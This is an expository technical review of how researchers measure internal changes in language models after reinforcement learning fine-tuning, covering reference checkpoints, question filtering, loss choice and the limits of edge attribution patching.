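# Internal metrics for tracking how reinforcement learning fine-tuning changes a language model

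## What changes inside a model, and what an internal metric can measure

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. During fine-tuning, the model writes answers to questions, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use the method to improve mathematical reasoning and programming, and to shape how chat assistants reply. An internal metric is a number that researchers compute from the model's inner workings before and after fine-tuning to find out what it changed.

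*Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark score shows whether a model improved but not where the change occurred. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy of a Mistral model of about 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 78.2 to 84.2 per cent after reinforcement learning. The extra correct answers could come from a new procedure, from more frequent use of one the model already had, or simply from writing the answer where the grading program looks for it.

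### Blocks that add to a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (28 to 32 in the models Zhang and colleagues studied). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

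Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the resulting sum, the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate. After layer ℓ it is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} (a_i + f_i)$$

where h₀ is the token's initial vector and aᵢ and fᵢ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer i. At the top of the stack a last matrix turns the sum into a score for every possible next token.

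Because the stream is a sum, researchers can separate out what each block added, and the output of a block in layer 3 is directly available to a block in layer 20. A connection from the output of one block to the input of a later one is called an edge.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The size of a single coordinate therefore has no fixed meaning, but the rotation preserves lengths and angles. Lengths still need careful interpretation, because a normalisation step rescales the stream before each block uses it.

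Researchers in this field often use the terms weights, activations, loss and gradient, but do not always distinguish them clearly. Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. Activations are the vectors that the model computes from a particular text, so they differ from prompt to prompt. A loss is a number that measures how poorly the model predicts some target text, and a gradient is the rate at which that loss would change if an activation or a weight changed slightly.

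An attribution estimates how much one part of a model contributed to the result. Activation patching measures this directly. *Beyond Patching* (2026) defines it as replacing a component's activation with one from a run on an altered prompt and observing the change in a measure of the task. Multiplying an output by a gradient approximates that experiment with less compute. For an edge, this product is the edge score.

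### How fine-tuning moves the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as a per-token update, in which the optimiser raises the probability of each token in the example, given the tokens before it. Developers use SFT mainly to teach a model the format of questions and answers.

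In online reinforcement learning the training text comes from the model itself. The current model samples answers to a prompt, each answer earns a single score (the reward), and the optimiser makes the tokens of well-rewarded answers more likely. Two algorithms dominate:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward. The update favours answers that beat the prediction, and a limit on each step keeps the model from moving too far at once.
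- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value network. It samples several answers to the same question and compares the reward of each with the average of the group.

The source of the reward is a separate choice. The reward can come from a model trained on human judgements, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes for PPO. It can also come from a program that compares a numerical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, in which case the reward is called verifiable.

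An optimiser that pursues reward alone may find text that scores well and reads badly, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for drift. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as the average of

$$\frac{1}{c}\, r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and c sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the SFT checkpoint where training started. Researchers usually measure internal change from the same checkpoint. Some training runs drop the penalty; Tan and colleagues trained models with and without it.

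Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is derived algebraically from the same objective, but its procedure is quite different. It takes fixed pairs of a better and a worse answer and widens the gap in probability between them, measured relative to the reference model. It uses no separate reward model, and the model generates no text during training. Zhang and colleagues use this difference in training text to explain why DPO changes a model's internals differently from PPO and GRPO.

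How much online reinforcement learning can do depends heavily on the model it starts from. Clay and colleagues rewarded several small models for producing one particular film quotation, with no credit for near misses. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5 per cent of samples before training and 99.9 per cent afterwards. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and still never did afterwards. A graded reward for close approximations raised the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from about 0.5 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, where the all-or-nothing reward had largely failed. So reinforcement learning often amplifies behaviour the model already shows and can sometimes go beyond it, but neither result shows which parts of the model are responsible.

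### Circuits, metrics and mechanisms

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. The best-known example comes from Elhage and colleagues, who studied toy transformers with only attention blocks and at most two layers. They found attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, and named them induction heads. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. A head in the second layer uses that record to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability of predicting it next. For example, if an unusual surname followed a first name earlier in the text, the model will predict that surname when the first name appears again. The second head depends on what the first one added to the stream,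 so these heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers.

That account is a claim about a learned mechanism. It identifies the parts and what each one computes, and it implies that the behaviour depends on them. Researchers could test this by removing either head, and the claim would be wrong if the model still continued the pattern.

A change in a metric is only weak evidence of how a model's inner workings have changed. Zhang and colleagues found that after PPO or GRPO the average edge score tended to be larger and the scores less concentrated on a few edges. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes the flow of information "more redundant and more flexible", and that this may explain better mathematical generalisation. These measurements do not establish redundancy. Testing for it would require disabling one pathway and seeing whether another takes over.

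Tan and colleagues raise the related objection that a strongly active circuit need not control the improvement from training, because a component can add a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that hardly affects the answer. They measure control separately, as how sensitive the log-likelihood of correct answers is to scaling a component's output.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how far apart the two kinds of claim can be. It maps which internal features of Qwen3-1.7B are active together. SFT changed this map by much more than the difference between repeated runs of the same training. In a causal test, the sources of the displaced connections mattered on average twelve times as much as a matched random set (3.5 times at the median). But a test of whether their importance was specific to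 the training stage gave a reversed result in two of three settings, and the third failed a quality check. The paper therefore claims "calibrated structural displacement, not a changed mechanism", which seems right.

Tests sometimes support a claim about mechanism. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) studies a model's tendency to answer from the text it is given rather than from memory, and estimates a direction in activation space for this tendency before any fine-tuning. Pushing activations along that direction made the starting model rely more on the text. Intervening on the same direction after training suppressed the gains from DPO and from one form of SFT, which is evidence that the gains depend on something the model already had.

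### Four quantities to compare

Researchers can compare weights, raw activations, edge scores or features across training. These comparisons differ in what they require besides the two models, and each additional input can change the result for reasons that have little to do with training.

Comparing weights requires only the two checkpoints. One subtracts the old matrices from the new and examines the size and shape of the difference. One can infer little about behaviour from the difference alone, and a small difference can have wide effects. In Chen and colleagues' SFT runs, the trainable parameters amounted to 0.37 per cent of the model, and 29 steps were enough to displace the map. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tries to link weight differences to behaviour by interpolating between two checkpoints and learning which parameter differences account for a given change in behaviour.

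Comparing raw activations requires running the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning. One can then compare the vectors' length, their direction, or how well they separate different kinds of input. The results may vary greatly between layers. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied GRPO on a multi-turn game and found the largest reorganisation in Qwen2.5-1.5B around layer 12, where a statistic for turn structure fell from 5,285 to 316. The same statistic was above 5,300 in layers 18 and 24 of the trained model, so someone who looked only at layer 12 would have concluded that the information was gone.

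Computing edge scores requires a text and a loss. These scores come closer to measuring what matters for the output, but they depend on every choice that goes into the loss.

Measuring features requires a text to run the model on and a dictionary of directions in its activations. A sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, learns this dictionary by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers take each direction to stand for one interpretable property, which lets them describe what kind of thing changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed such features through GRPO training and found that those rising with the reward mostly marked paragraph boundaries, new lines, markdown and the breaks between reasoning steps. The model's behaviour was consistent with this. After training on GSM8K, strict accuracy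 on MATH-500, a harder benchmark, rose by 0.13 but lenient accuracy rose by only 0.03, which suggests that most of what carried over was format.

Zhang and colleagues' main metric, activation intensity, is the mean absolute edge score, where an edge score multiplies an activation by a gradient. Despite its name, the metric can therefore change when the activations stay the same size. Suppose a block adds a vector of length 10 to the stream, and the gradient at a later block points the same way with length 0.02. The score has magnitude 0.2. If training leaves the block's output unchanged but the gradient grows to 0.03, activation intensity on that edge rises by half, to 0.3.

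Zhang and colleagues' own figures show how strongly the loss can affect the metric. On problems from the MATH benchmark, the Mistral model's activation intensity before reinforcement learning was about 700 times higher when they computed the loss over the first 10 per cent of the average answer length than over the first 3 per cent. The weights were identical and the questions came from the same pool, so the internal signals probably did not differ by anything like that factor. A likelier reason is that answers open with formulaic words, which the model can predict with near certainty. When the model is almost certain of the next token, the gradient is close to zero, and so are the edge scores.

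Specialists also confuse these quantities. Tan and colleagues correctly describe the metric as a mean of edge magnitudes in one passage, but in another they mistakenly equate the activation magnitude that Zhang and colleagues tracked with the average length of a component's output vector. A result about one quantity does not carry over to the other.

A sound comparison therefore starts with choosing the two checkpoints, the questions, and the stretch of text over which to compute the loss. The researcher then scores the connections and summarizes the scores with a few statistics, such as their mean, the entropy of their histogram, and the weight of their tails. These summaries are interpreted alongside the other quantities. If edge scores rise while the activations stay the same size, for instance, the researcher checks the gradients before concluding that the signals are stronger. Finally,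 the researcher removes or rescales the components identified by the scores, in both models, and checks whether the trained model loses what it gained from training.

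## Choosing the models, the questions and the text to compare

### The reference model

How much a metric appears to change depends on the model one measures from. Write B, S and R for the model after pretraining, after SFT and after reinforcement learning, and M for the value of any internal metric on a fixed set of questions and text. Then

$$M(R) - M(B) = [M(S) - M(B)] + [M(R) - M(S)]$$

Comparing only R with B gives the sum without showing how much of it came from SFT. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem. In all four of their model pairs, they used as the reference the SFT checkpoint from which reinforcement learning or preference training started.

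Tan and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, without SFT. They also measured changes from the start of reinforcement learning, but these changes include more than they would if the model had first gone through SFT. Without SFT, a model may not reliably answer in the expected format and stop, so during reinforcement learning it has to learn whichever of these behaviours earn reward, along with any mathematics.

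Results for their second model, Llama-3.2-3B, suggest how large that part can be. Before training, it solved 10.0 per cent of GSM8K problems in a single attempt, but 79.6 per cent at least once over repeated attempts. GRPO raised these figures to 16.4 and 83.0 per cent. The model could already reach most of the answers, so much of what it could gain from training was the ability to reach them more reliably.

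An SFT checkpoint also reflects its earlier training. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K and MATH before using the same datasets for reinforcement learning, so that pair shows what a reward adds on data the model has already seen. The reference in the Distilled-Qwen pair learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that had gone through reinforcement learning, so it probably already had some of the behaviour that reinforcement learning produces.

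For most purposes, the best reference is the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began. Someone who wants to know how a finished model differs from a pretrained one should measure B, S and R, and report the changes from B to S and from S to R.

### End points, checkpoints and matched runs

Comparing a model only before and after training takes little compute, but it misses changes that rise and fall in between. Zhang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on GSM8K and measured it at a series of checkpoints. In one run, activation intensity peaked around step 120, in the middle of training, so the size of the reported change depends on which checkpoint is used as the end point.

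A series of checkpoints also gives researchers more chances to find the result they expect. Zhang and colleagues highlighted the stretches in which accuracy rose fastest (steps 60 to 120 in one run, 40 to 100 in the other) and marked each metric's extreme value "in the expected direction" within them. Any noisy curve has extremes, so this procedure favours the hypothesis. Choosing the checkpoint by a rule that doesn't depend on the metric is safer. Tan and colleagues, for example, take their main results from step 1,000 of 1,500 for every run they compare.

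The four main pairs in Zhang and colleagues' study are models that other groups had already released, so the study did not require any training for them, and anyone can download the same weights. The pairs also cover several model families, so a pattern they all share is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But they differ in architecture, SFT data, reward and algorithm. The only pair that used DPO is also the only one built on its particular Qwen2.5 checkpoint and data. When DPO appears to change a model's internals differently from PPO and GRPO, the algorithm is therefore only one possible reason.

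Matched runs remove most of these alternatives. Tan and colleagues' paired runs share their initial weights, data order and schedule, and differ only in whether the training loss includes the extra term they propose. Two other studies compare reinforcement learning with SFT under matched conditions. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same base on identical data. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues used the same maths problems, the same model and similar hyperparameters for both methods.

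Even when the two methods use identical data, they train on different text, because online reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers. This difference is inherent to the methods, so it does not invalidate the comparison. A small difference between matched runs still means little until the runs have been repeated with different random seeds.

### Which questions to keep

Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models on GSM8K, MATH and College Math. They had both models answer the questions, then used a series of filters to narrow the sample.

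They keep only the questions that both models answer correctly. Without this filter, a metric could change just because the trained model makes fewer mistakes. If wrong answers are more rambling, and rambling text produces larger edge scores, the average score would fall as accuracy rose, even if the model processed each kind of answer as before.

Keeping only the questions that both models answer correctly excludes every problem the model learned to solve during training, which is a serious limitation in a study of learning. The Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by six percentage points, but none of the newly solved questions can enter the sample. The results therefore describe how training changed the model's handling of problems it could already solve. The remaining questions may also be a small and easy part of the benchmark, because the subset cannot be larger than the weaker model's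 share of correct answers. That limit is 29.1 per cent of MATH and 17.5 per cent of College Math for the Mistral pair, but 88.4 per cent of MATH for the Distilled-Qwen pair, so the same benchmark can yield very different subsets for different pairs.

Luck also affects which questions pass the filter. Tan and colleagues used the same filter on Logic-graph, a set of 100 logic puzzles, and kept only 19 to 23 questions. Their base model solved 19.3 per cent of the puzzles in a single attempt, but 87.0 per cent at least once in 64 attempts. It could therefore solve most of the excluded puzzles given enough attempts, so another round of sampling could have produced a noticeably different subset.

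The subset also changes with the trained model. Tan and colleagues compared four trained models with one base model, and each pair had its own set of questions that both models answered correctly, and therefore its own baseline. Their table gives the baseline for only one pair. A researcher with several trained models should either use only questions that all of them solve or report a separate baseline for each.

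It would also help to keep the questions that only the trained model solves as a separate group. The reference model has no correct answer of its own to these, but both models can score the trained model's answer.

Zhang and colleagues next filter by length. They compute the mean length of both models' answers to the questions both got right, and keep a question only if each answer is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that mean. The difference between the two lengths, divided by their average, must also be below 0.5. If the mean is 300 tokens, each answer must have between 150 and 450. Answers of 200 and 320 tokens pass both filters, because 120/260 is 0.46. Answers of 200 and 340 tokens fail the second, because 140/270 is 0.52.

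These limits prevent a few very short or very long answers from distorting the average, and they keep the two models' texts roughly comparable. But the limit on the difference requires the longer answer to be less than five-thirds the length of the shorter. If reinforcement learning taught a model to check its work, and checking doubled the length of its solutions, the filter would discard those solutions.

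The loss then covers only the opening of each answer. The truncation fraction α sets the length of that opening relative to the mean answer length. Zhang and colleagues used values of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, or 9, 30, 90 and 150 tokens in the example above. Truncation gives every answer in a comparison the same number of scored tokens and saves memory. Zhang and colleagues still have no results for some settings, which exceeded the memory of their two 80-gigabyte GPUs.

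The part of an answer that the window covers strongly affects the comparison. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of models before and after reinforcement learning. The average difference was largest near the beginning of the answer, fell through the middle, and rose modestly towards the end, where models format the result and stop. A window of 3 per cent therefore covers an unusual stretch of text, and even a window of 50 per cent omits the end of a typical answer. Using several fractions, as Zhang and colleagues did, is sensible.

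Finally, they drew 100 question pairs at random from the remaining pool for each combination of dataset and α. Using the same 100 questions at every α would be slightly better, because the choice of questions then couldn't explain any difference between values of α.

### Whose answer to score

In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, each model reads its own answer, and the loss is the average negative log-probability of that answer's tokens. The reference model and the trained model are therefore scored on different texts, which introduces a confound. One can derive this confound from the loss at a single position.

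Let z_v be the model's raw score, or logit, for token v, and let s be the token that the model actually wrote. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_s = -z_s + \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_s} = -(1 - p_s), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad (v \neq s)$$

The gradient at the written token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and the gradients at all the other tokens' logits add up to the same size. Every gradient deeper in the model is computed by multiplying these numbers back through the layers. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the gradient at the token's logit falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and every edge score that depends on this position shrinks with it, even if no circuit has changed.

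For example, suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens and training did nothing but multiply the last matrix by about 2.1. That alone would take the probability from 0.90 to 0.99, and every block below would compute exactly what it computed before. The edge scores would fall to about a fifth of their old values. (They would not fall to a tenth, because the larger matrix also magnifies the gradient on its way back.)

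Greater confidence on its own lowers edge scores, so it cannot explain the rise in activation intensity that Zhang and colleagues report for PPO and GRPO. But it could hide a rise in a connection's influence on the logits. If that influence grew by half while the average 1 − p fell from 0.15 to 0.10, the edge score would not change. A flat result, such as the one for DPO, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how confident each model was.

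One cannot assume that reinforcement learning makes models more confident. Meng and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, changing only the upper limit on how far one update may raise a token's probability. At the positions where the trained model differed most from the base model, the version trained with the looser limit was less certain of the next token than the version trained with the tighter limit. Lower confidence raises edge scores, so it could explain a reported increase in them.

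The sampling temperature, which controls how often a model writes a token other than the most likely one, similarly changes the edge scores even when the weights are the same. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. If it always writes the likelier token, the gradient at that token's logit is 0.3. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it writes the less likely token 30 per cent of the time, with a gradient of 0.7, and the average gradient rises to 0.42.

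One alternative is to score both models on the same fixed text, such as a verified solution, so that any difference must come from the models. The text may still be closer to what one model usually writes than to what the other does. Tan and colleagues do this for their control coefficient, which uses the log-likelihood of one correct answer per question. They point out that a higher likelihood for one reference answer is not the same as a higher expected reward when the model writes its own answers.

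Using a fixed text also does not remove the effect of confidence, since one model can give a token a probability of 0.90 and another 0.99. Dividing the edge scores by the loss removes most of this effect. When p is close to 1, −log p nearly equals 1 − p, so the ratio of gradient to loss is 0.95 at a probability of 0.90 and 0.99 at a probability of 0.99. The correction works less well for uncertain tokens, for which the ratio is lower (0.58 at a probability of 0.3). Tan and colleagues' coefficient already includes division by the log-likelihood, though they introduced it because the quantity they would otherwise divide by can be zero or change sign.

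A fuller comparison has both models score both sets of answers. Let M(R, r) be the metric for the trained model on its own answers, M(S, s) the metric for the reference model on its own answers, and M(S, r) the metric for the reference model on the trained model's answers. The usual comparison then splits into two parts:

$$M(R,r) - M(S,s) = \underbrace{[M(R,r) - M(S,r)]}_{\text{change in the model}} + \underbrace{[M(S,r) - M(S,s)]}_{\text{change in the text}}$$

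One can make the same split using the reference model's answers. If the two versions give different results, the effect of training depends on the text. The whole design takes four scoring runs per question instead of the usual two, but no further training or generation, and it is probably the best default.

Meng and colleagues used part of this design by scoring both models on the trained model's answers. When they followed a model through training, they also scored every checkpoint on the final model's answers, so differences in the text could not cause any of the change. In a comparison with SFT, they note that the base model may have looked more uncertain partly because the answers came from the fine-tuned model.

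On this shared text, they found almost no difference between the two models at more than 83 per cent of token positions for one version of Qwen2.5-32B, and at more than 98 per cent for another. This does not solve the confidence problem. They measure difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69, and treat values above 0.1 as high. If there are two possible tokens and the probability of one rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the divergence is only about 0.02, even though the gradient at the logit falls tenfold.

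The remaining option is to replace the loss with a logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus that of a chosen wrong one. Its gradients with respect to those two logits are always 1 and −1, no matter how confident the model is. But changes of scale still affect it. In the example with the enlarged last matrix, edge scores based on a logit difference would rise by a factor of 2.1.

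A logit difference requires a position where one token is clearly right and another clearly wrong. It suits a question such as which of two names completes a sentence. It is less useful for a 300-token solution, where the choice of method may matter more than any single digit. Standard edge attribution patching also requires an altered prompt that lines up with the original but does not produce the behaviour. *Beyond Patching* notes that such pairs are feasible for tasks built from templates but much harder to construct for multi-step behaviour.

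### What a report must state

Edge scores depend on so many choices that a reader needs all of them to repeat or judge a comparison. Zhang and colleagues give every filter setting, but not the prompt template or the sampling temperature for the analysis. Meng and colleagues do give their sampling settings: temperature 1, 32 answers per problem, and a restriction to the likeliest tokens that together hold 70 per cent of the probability. A report should state at least:

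- the reference model, how its developers trained it, and whether reinforcement learning started from it;
- the prompt template for each model, since a pretrained model may handle chat formatting badly;
- the sampling temperature and any other decoding limits;
- each filter, with the number of questions left after it;
- the truncation fraction, and the window it gives in tokens;
- whose answers each model scored, and the average 1 − p of each model on them.

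## Scoring every connection with one backward pass

Once the models, the questions and the scored stretch of answer are fixed, Zhang and colleagues use edge attribution patching (EAP) to estimate how much removing each connection inside each model would change the loss, without removing any. Other researchers developed EAP to find circuits in small models, where it only has to pick out a few important connections. Comparing a model before and after training is more demanding, because an average over all connections depends on the size of every score.

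### The model as a graph

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so we can draw the model as a directed graph. The nodes are the embedding, the blocks and the output layer, and each node has an edge to every later one. A model with L layers has 2L blocks and (2L + 1)(2L + 2)/2 edges, or 2,145 edges for 32 layers.

Zhang and colleagues list a smaller set of edges, which connects attention blocks only to the inputs of feed-forward blocks, and feed-forward blocks only to the inputs of attention blocks or to the output layer. Yet they also describe each block's input as the sum of all earlier outputs, which implies the full set. The average depends on which edges the code scores, so anyone repeating their analysis would need to check this.

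Researchers who look for circuits usually divide the model more finely, treating each attention head as a separate node with three inputs (the query, key and value, which determine which positions the head reads from and what it copies). *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Counted the same way, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 1.6 million.

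### Removing one edge at a time

The exact score of an edge is the loss with the edge removed minus the loss with it intact:

$$I(O,H) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{removed}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{intact}}$$

O is the output of the sending block and H is the input of the receiving block. Removing the connection means subtracting O from the copy of the stream that the receiving block reads, while leaving O in place for every other block. If this raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.55, the score is 0.15, and the connection was helping the model predict the answer.

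Zhang and colleagues attribute this definition to Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an algorithm that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, testing each node's incoming edges in turn. It replaces what the edge carries with the corresponding activation from a contrasting prompt, then measures how much further the model's output probabilities move from the original ones. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The measured effect of an edge therefore depends on which edges ACDC has already deleted, whereas the formula above gives each edge's effect in the intact model.

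Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small reads that a war lasted from 1517 to 15__ and has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

*Beyond Patching* notes that exact scoring needs a forward pass for every edge. For a 7-billion-parameter model with about 2,000 edges, scoring the edges on 100 questions would take about 200,000 passes for each dataset and truncation fraction. Zhang and colleagues use eight models, three datasets and four fractions, which would require nearly 20 million passes. Scoring individual heads would multiply the number of passes by several hundred. EAP needs only 100 forward and 100 backward passes for each combination of model, dataset and fraction. A few thousand exact removals are still practical, and they are enough to check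 EAP's estimates.

### Estimating every removal from the gradient

EAP treats the loss as a function of the receiving block's input and asks what happens when that input changes from H to H − O. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(H - O) = \mathcal{L}(H) - \langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\langle O,\, \nabla_H^2 \mathcal{L}\; O\rangle - \dots$$

Dropping everything after the first-order term leaves the EAP score:

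$$I_{\text{EAP}}(O,H) = -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean that one multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products, over all coordinates and all token positions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the question and answer through the model, store the output of every block, and compute the loss on the chosen stretch of the answer.
2. Run one backward pass and store the gradient at the input of every block.
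3. For each sender and each later receiver, multiply the stored output by the stored gradient, add up the products and reverse the sign.

No edge needs a separate pass, because the output depends only on the sender and the gradient depends only on the receiver. Tan and colleagues use the same first-order approximation for their control coefficients, but apply it to an adjustable gate on each component instead of to an edge.

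The second step is easy to get wrong because information at any point on the residual stream can either enter the next block or bypass it and reach all the later ones. If the code computes the gradient at the shared stream, the result sums both routes. The score then estimates the effect of removing O from this block and from everything after it, which is the sum of many edge scores. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by defining the gradient at the input of the receiving node. Zhang and colleagues write it as the gradient with respect to the hidden state, which could mean either the shared stream or the receiving node's input.

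### Where a straight line goes wrong

EAP assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate as the edge is removed. When the change is large, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the receiving input is a single number h, the loss is (h − 3)², and two blocks contribute 2 and 1.5, so h = 3.5. The gradient is 2(3.5 − 3) = 1. EAP estimates that removing the first contribution changes the loss by −2 × 1 = −2, an improvement. In fact, removing it lowers h to 1.5 and raises the loss from 0.25 to 2.25, a change of +2. The loss falls until h reaches 3 and then rises, but the gradient at h = 3.5 reflects only the fall.

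One remedy is to average the gradient over the whole path. As h goes from 3.5 to 1.5, the gradient falls steadily from 1 to −3, with an average of −1. Multiplying this average by the change in h, −2, gives +2, the exact answer. Another is to keep the second-order term of the expansion, which here adds 4 to the estimate of −2 and also gives +2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction of this kind.

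Hanna and colleagues built path averaging into EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the original prompt and a contrasting prompt in several proportions, runs the whole model on each blend, and averages the gradients. Five such runs score all the edges. The toy example varied only the input of one block, but here every activation in the model changes together, so the average is no longer guaranteed to give the correct score for any single edge.

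The estimate also depends on where the points lie along the path. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that the original code places them at the ends of equal intervals, and that using the midpoints gives a smaller error for the same amount of computation. In the toy example, five points at the interval ends give an estimate of 1.2, while five midpoints give exactly 2. Still, a rough average may be good enough for finding circuits. When Hanna and colleagues averaged the gradients from just the two prompts, with no points in between, the full method did better than this average on only one of their six tasks.

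In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied two ways gradients can miss an important component. The first occurs when attention is saturated. Suppose two token positions compete for a head's attention, and the weight on one of them is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its lead over the other. At d = 6 the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If a replacement lowers d by 8, the weight falls to 0.12, but a straight-line estimate of the drop is only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues corrected this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

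The other way the estimate can go wrong is through cancellation. A component may raise the loss by 1.00 through one route and lower it by 0.90 through another, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate overstates the second effect by 10%, the total shrinks to 0.01. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with one layer's contribution blocked each time, then average the absolute values of the results. They don't recommend this for edges, because scoring edges separately already separates many of the competing routes.

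Flat regions are a particular problem when comparing trained models, because gradients shrink as a model becomes more confident. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that when the gradient is close to zero, the score is small no matter how much the activation matters. A low score may therefore mean that the connection is unimportant, or that the model is so confident that a small change to the activation wouldn't change its prediction, though removing the connection completely might.

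EAP fails when the loss is the KL divergence between the disturbed model and the original one, because every score is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that this divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero. EAP-IG can use this loss because it also takes gradients on blended inputs.

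### What to put in place of an output

Removing an output means replacing it with something else, and zero is only one option. If r is the replacement, the first-order score becomes

$$\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, r - O\rangle$$

Zhang and colleagues use this formula with r = 0. Syed and colleagues, who introduced EAP, take r from a contrasting prompt. A third option is to set r to the block's average output over many prompts.

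What an edge's score measures depends on what replaces the output. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and the contrasting prompt has "key" in place of "keys". Replacing an output with the one from the contrasting prompt measures only what the edge contributes to telling plural from singular. An edge that carries the same information in both prompts, such as that a verb should come next, gets a score of zero. Replacing the output with zero counts both kinds of information. Replacing it with the average counts whatever distinguishes this prompt from a typical one.

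Setting a block's output to zero can be misleading because the block may never produce anything close to zero. Part of its output may be nearly the same for every prompt, so later blocks have always received that part during training. Removing it gives them an input unlike any they normally receive. The loss may then rise because the unfamiliar input disrupts the model, even if the edge carried nothing relevant to the question. Hanna and colleagues repeat this warning from earlier work, which also advises against using averages because the average of many outputs need not resemble any real one. Hanna and colleagues still consider averages a reasonable alternative in practice.

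Contrasting prompts can work worse than zeros. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose weights had been compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with those from contrasting inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. They conclude that circuit-finding methods are very sensitive to the choice of replacement values.

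Replacing outputs with zero or with their averages is practical for long mathematical solutions because neither needs a second, matched prompt. Averages require an extra pass over the sample, but they usually change the receiving input less, which suits a straight-line approximation better. Reporting scores with both replacements would be worthwhile because if training raised the scores with zero but not with the average, the change would probably lie in the part of the outputs that is common to all questions.

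### Why the scores entering a block can cancel

Since normalisation rescales each block's input to a standard size, doubling the input leaves the block's output unchanged, and so does multiplying it by any other positive number c. If H changes only for this block, then

$$\mathcal{L}(cH) = \mathcal{L}(H) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d}{dc}\mathcal{L}(cH)\Big|_{c=1} = \langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, H\rangle = 0$$

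Since H is the sum of all the incoming outputs Oᵢ, it follows that

$$\sum_i I_{\text{EAP}}(O_i,H) = -\sum_i \langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O_i\rangle = 0$$

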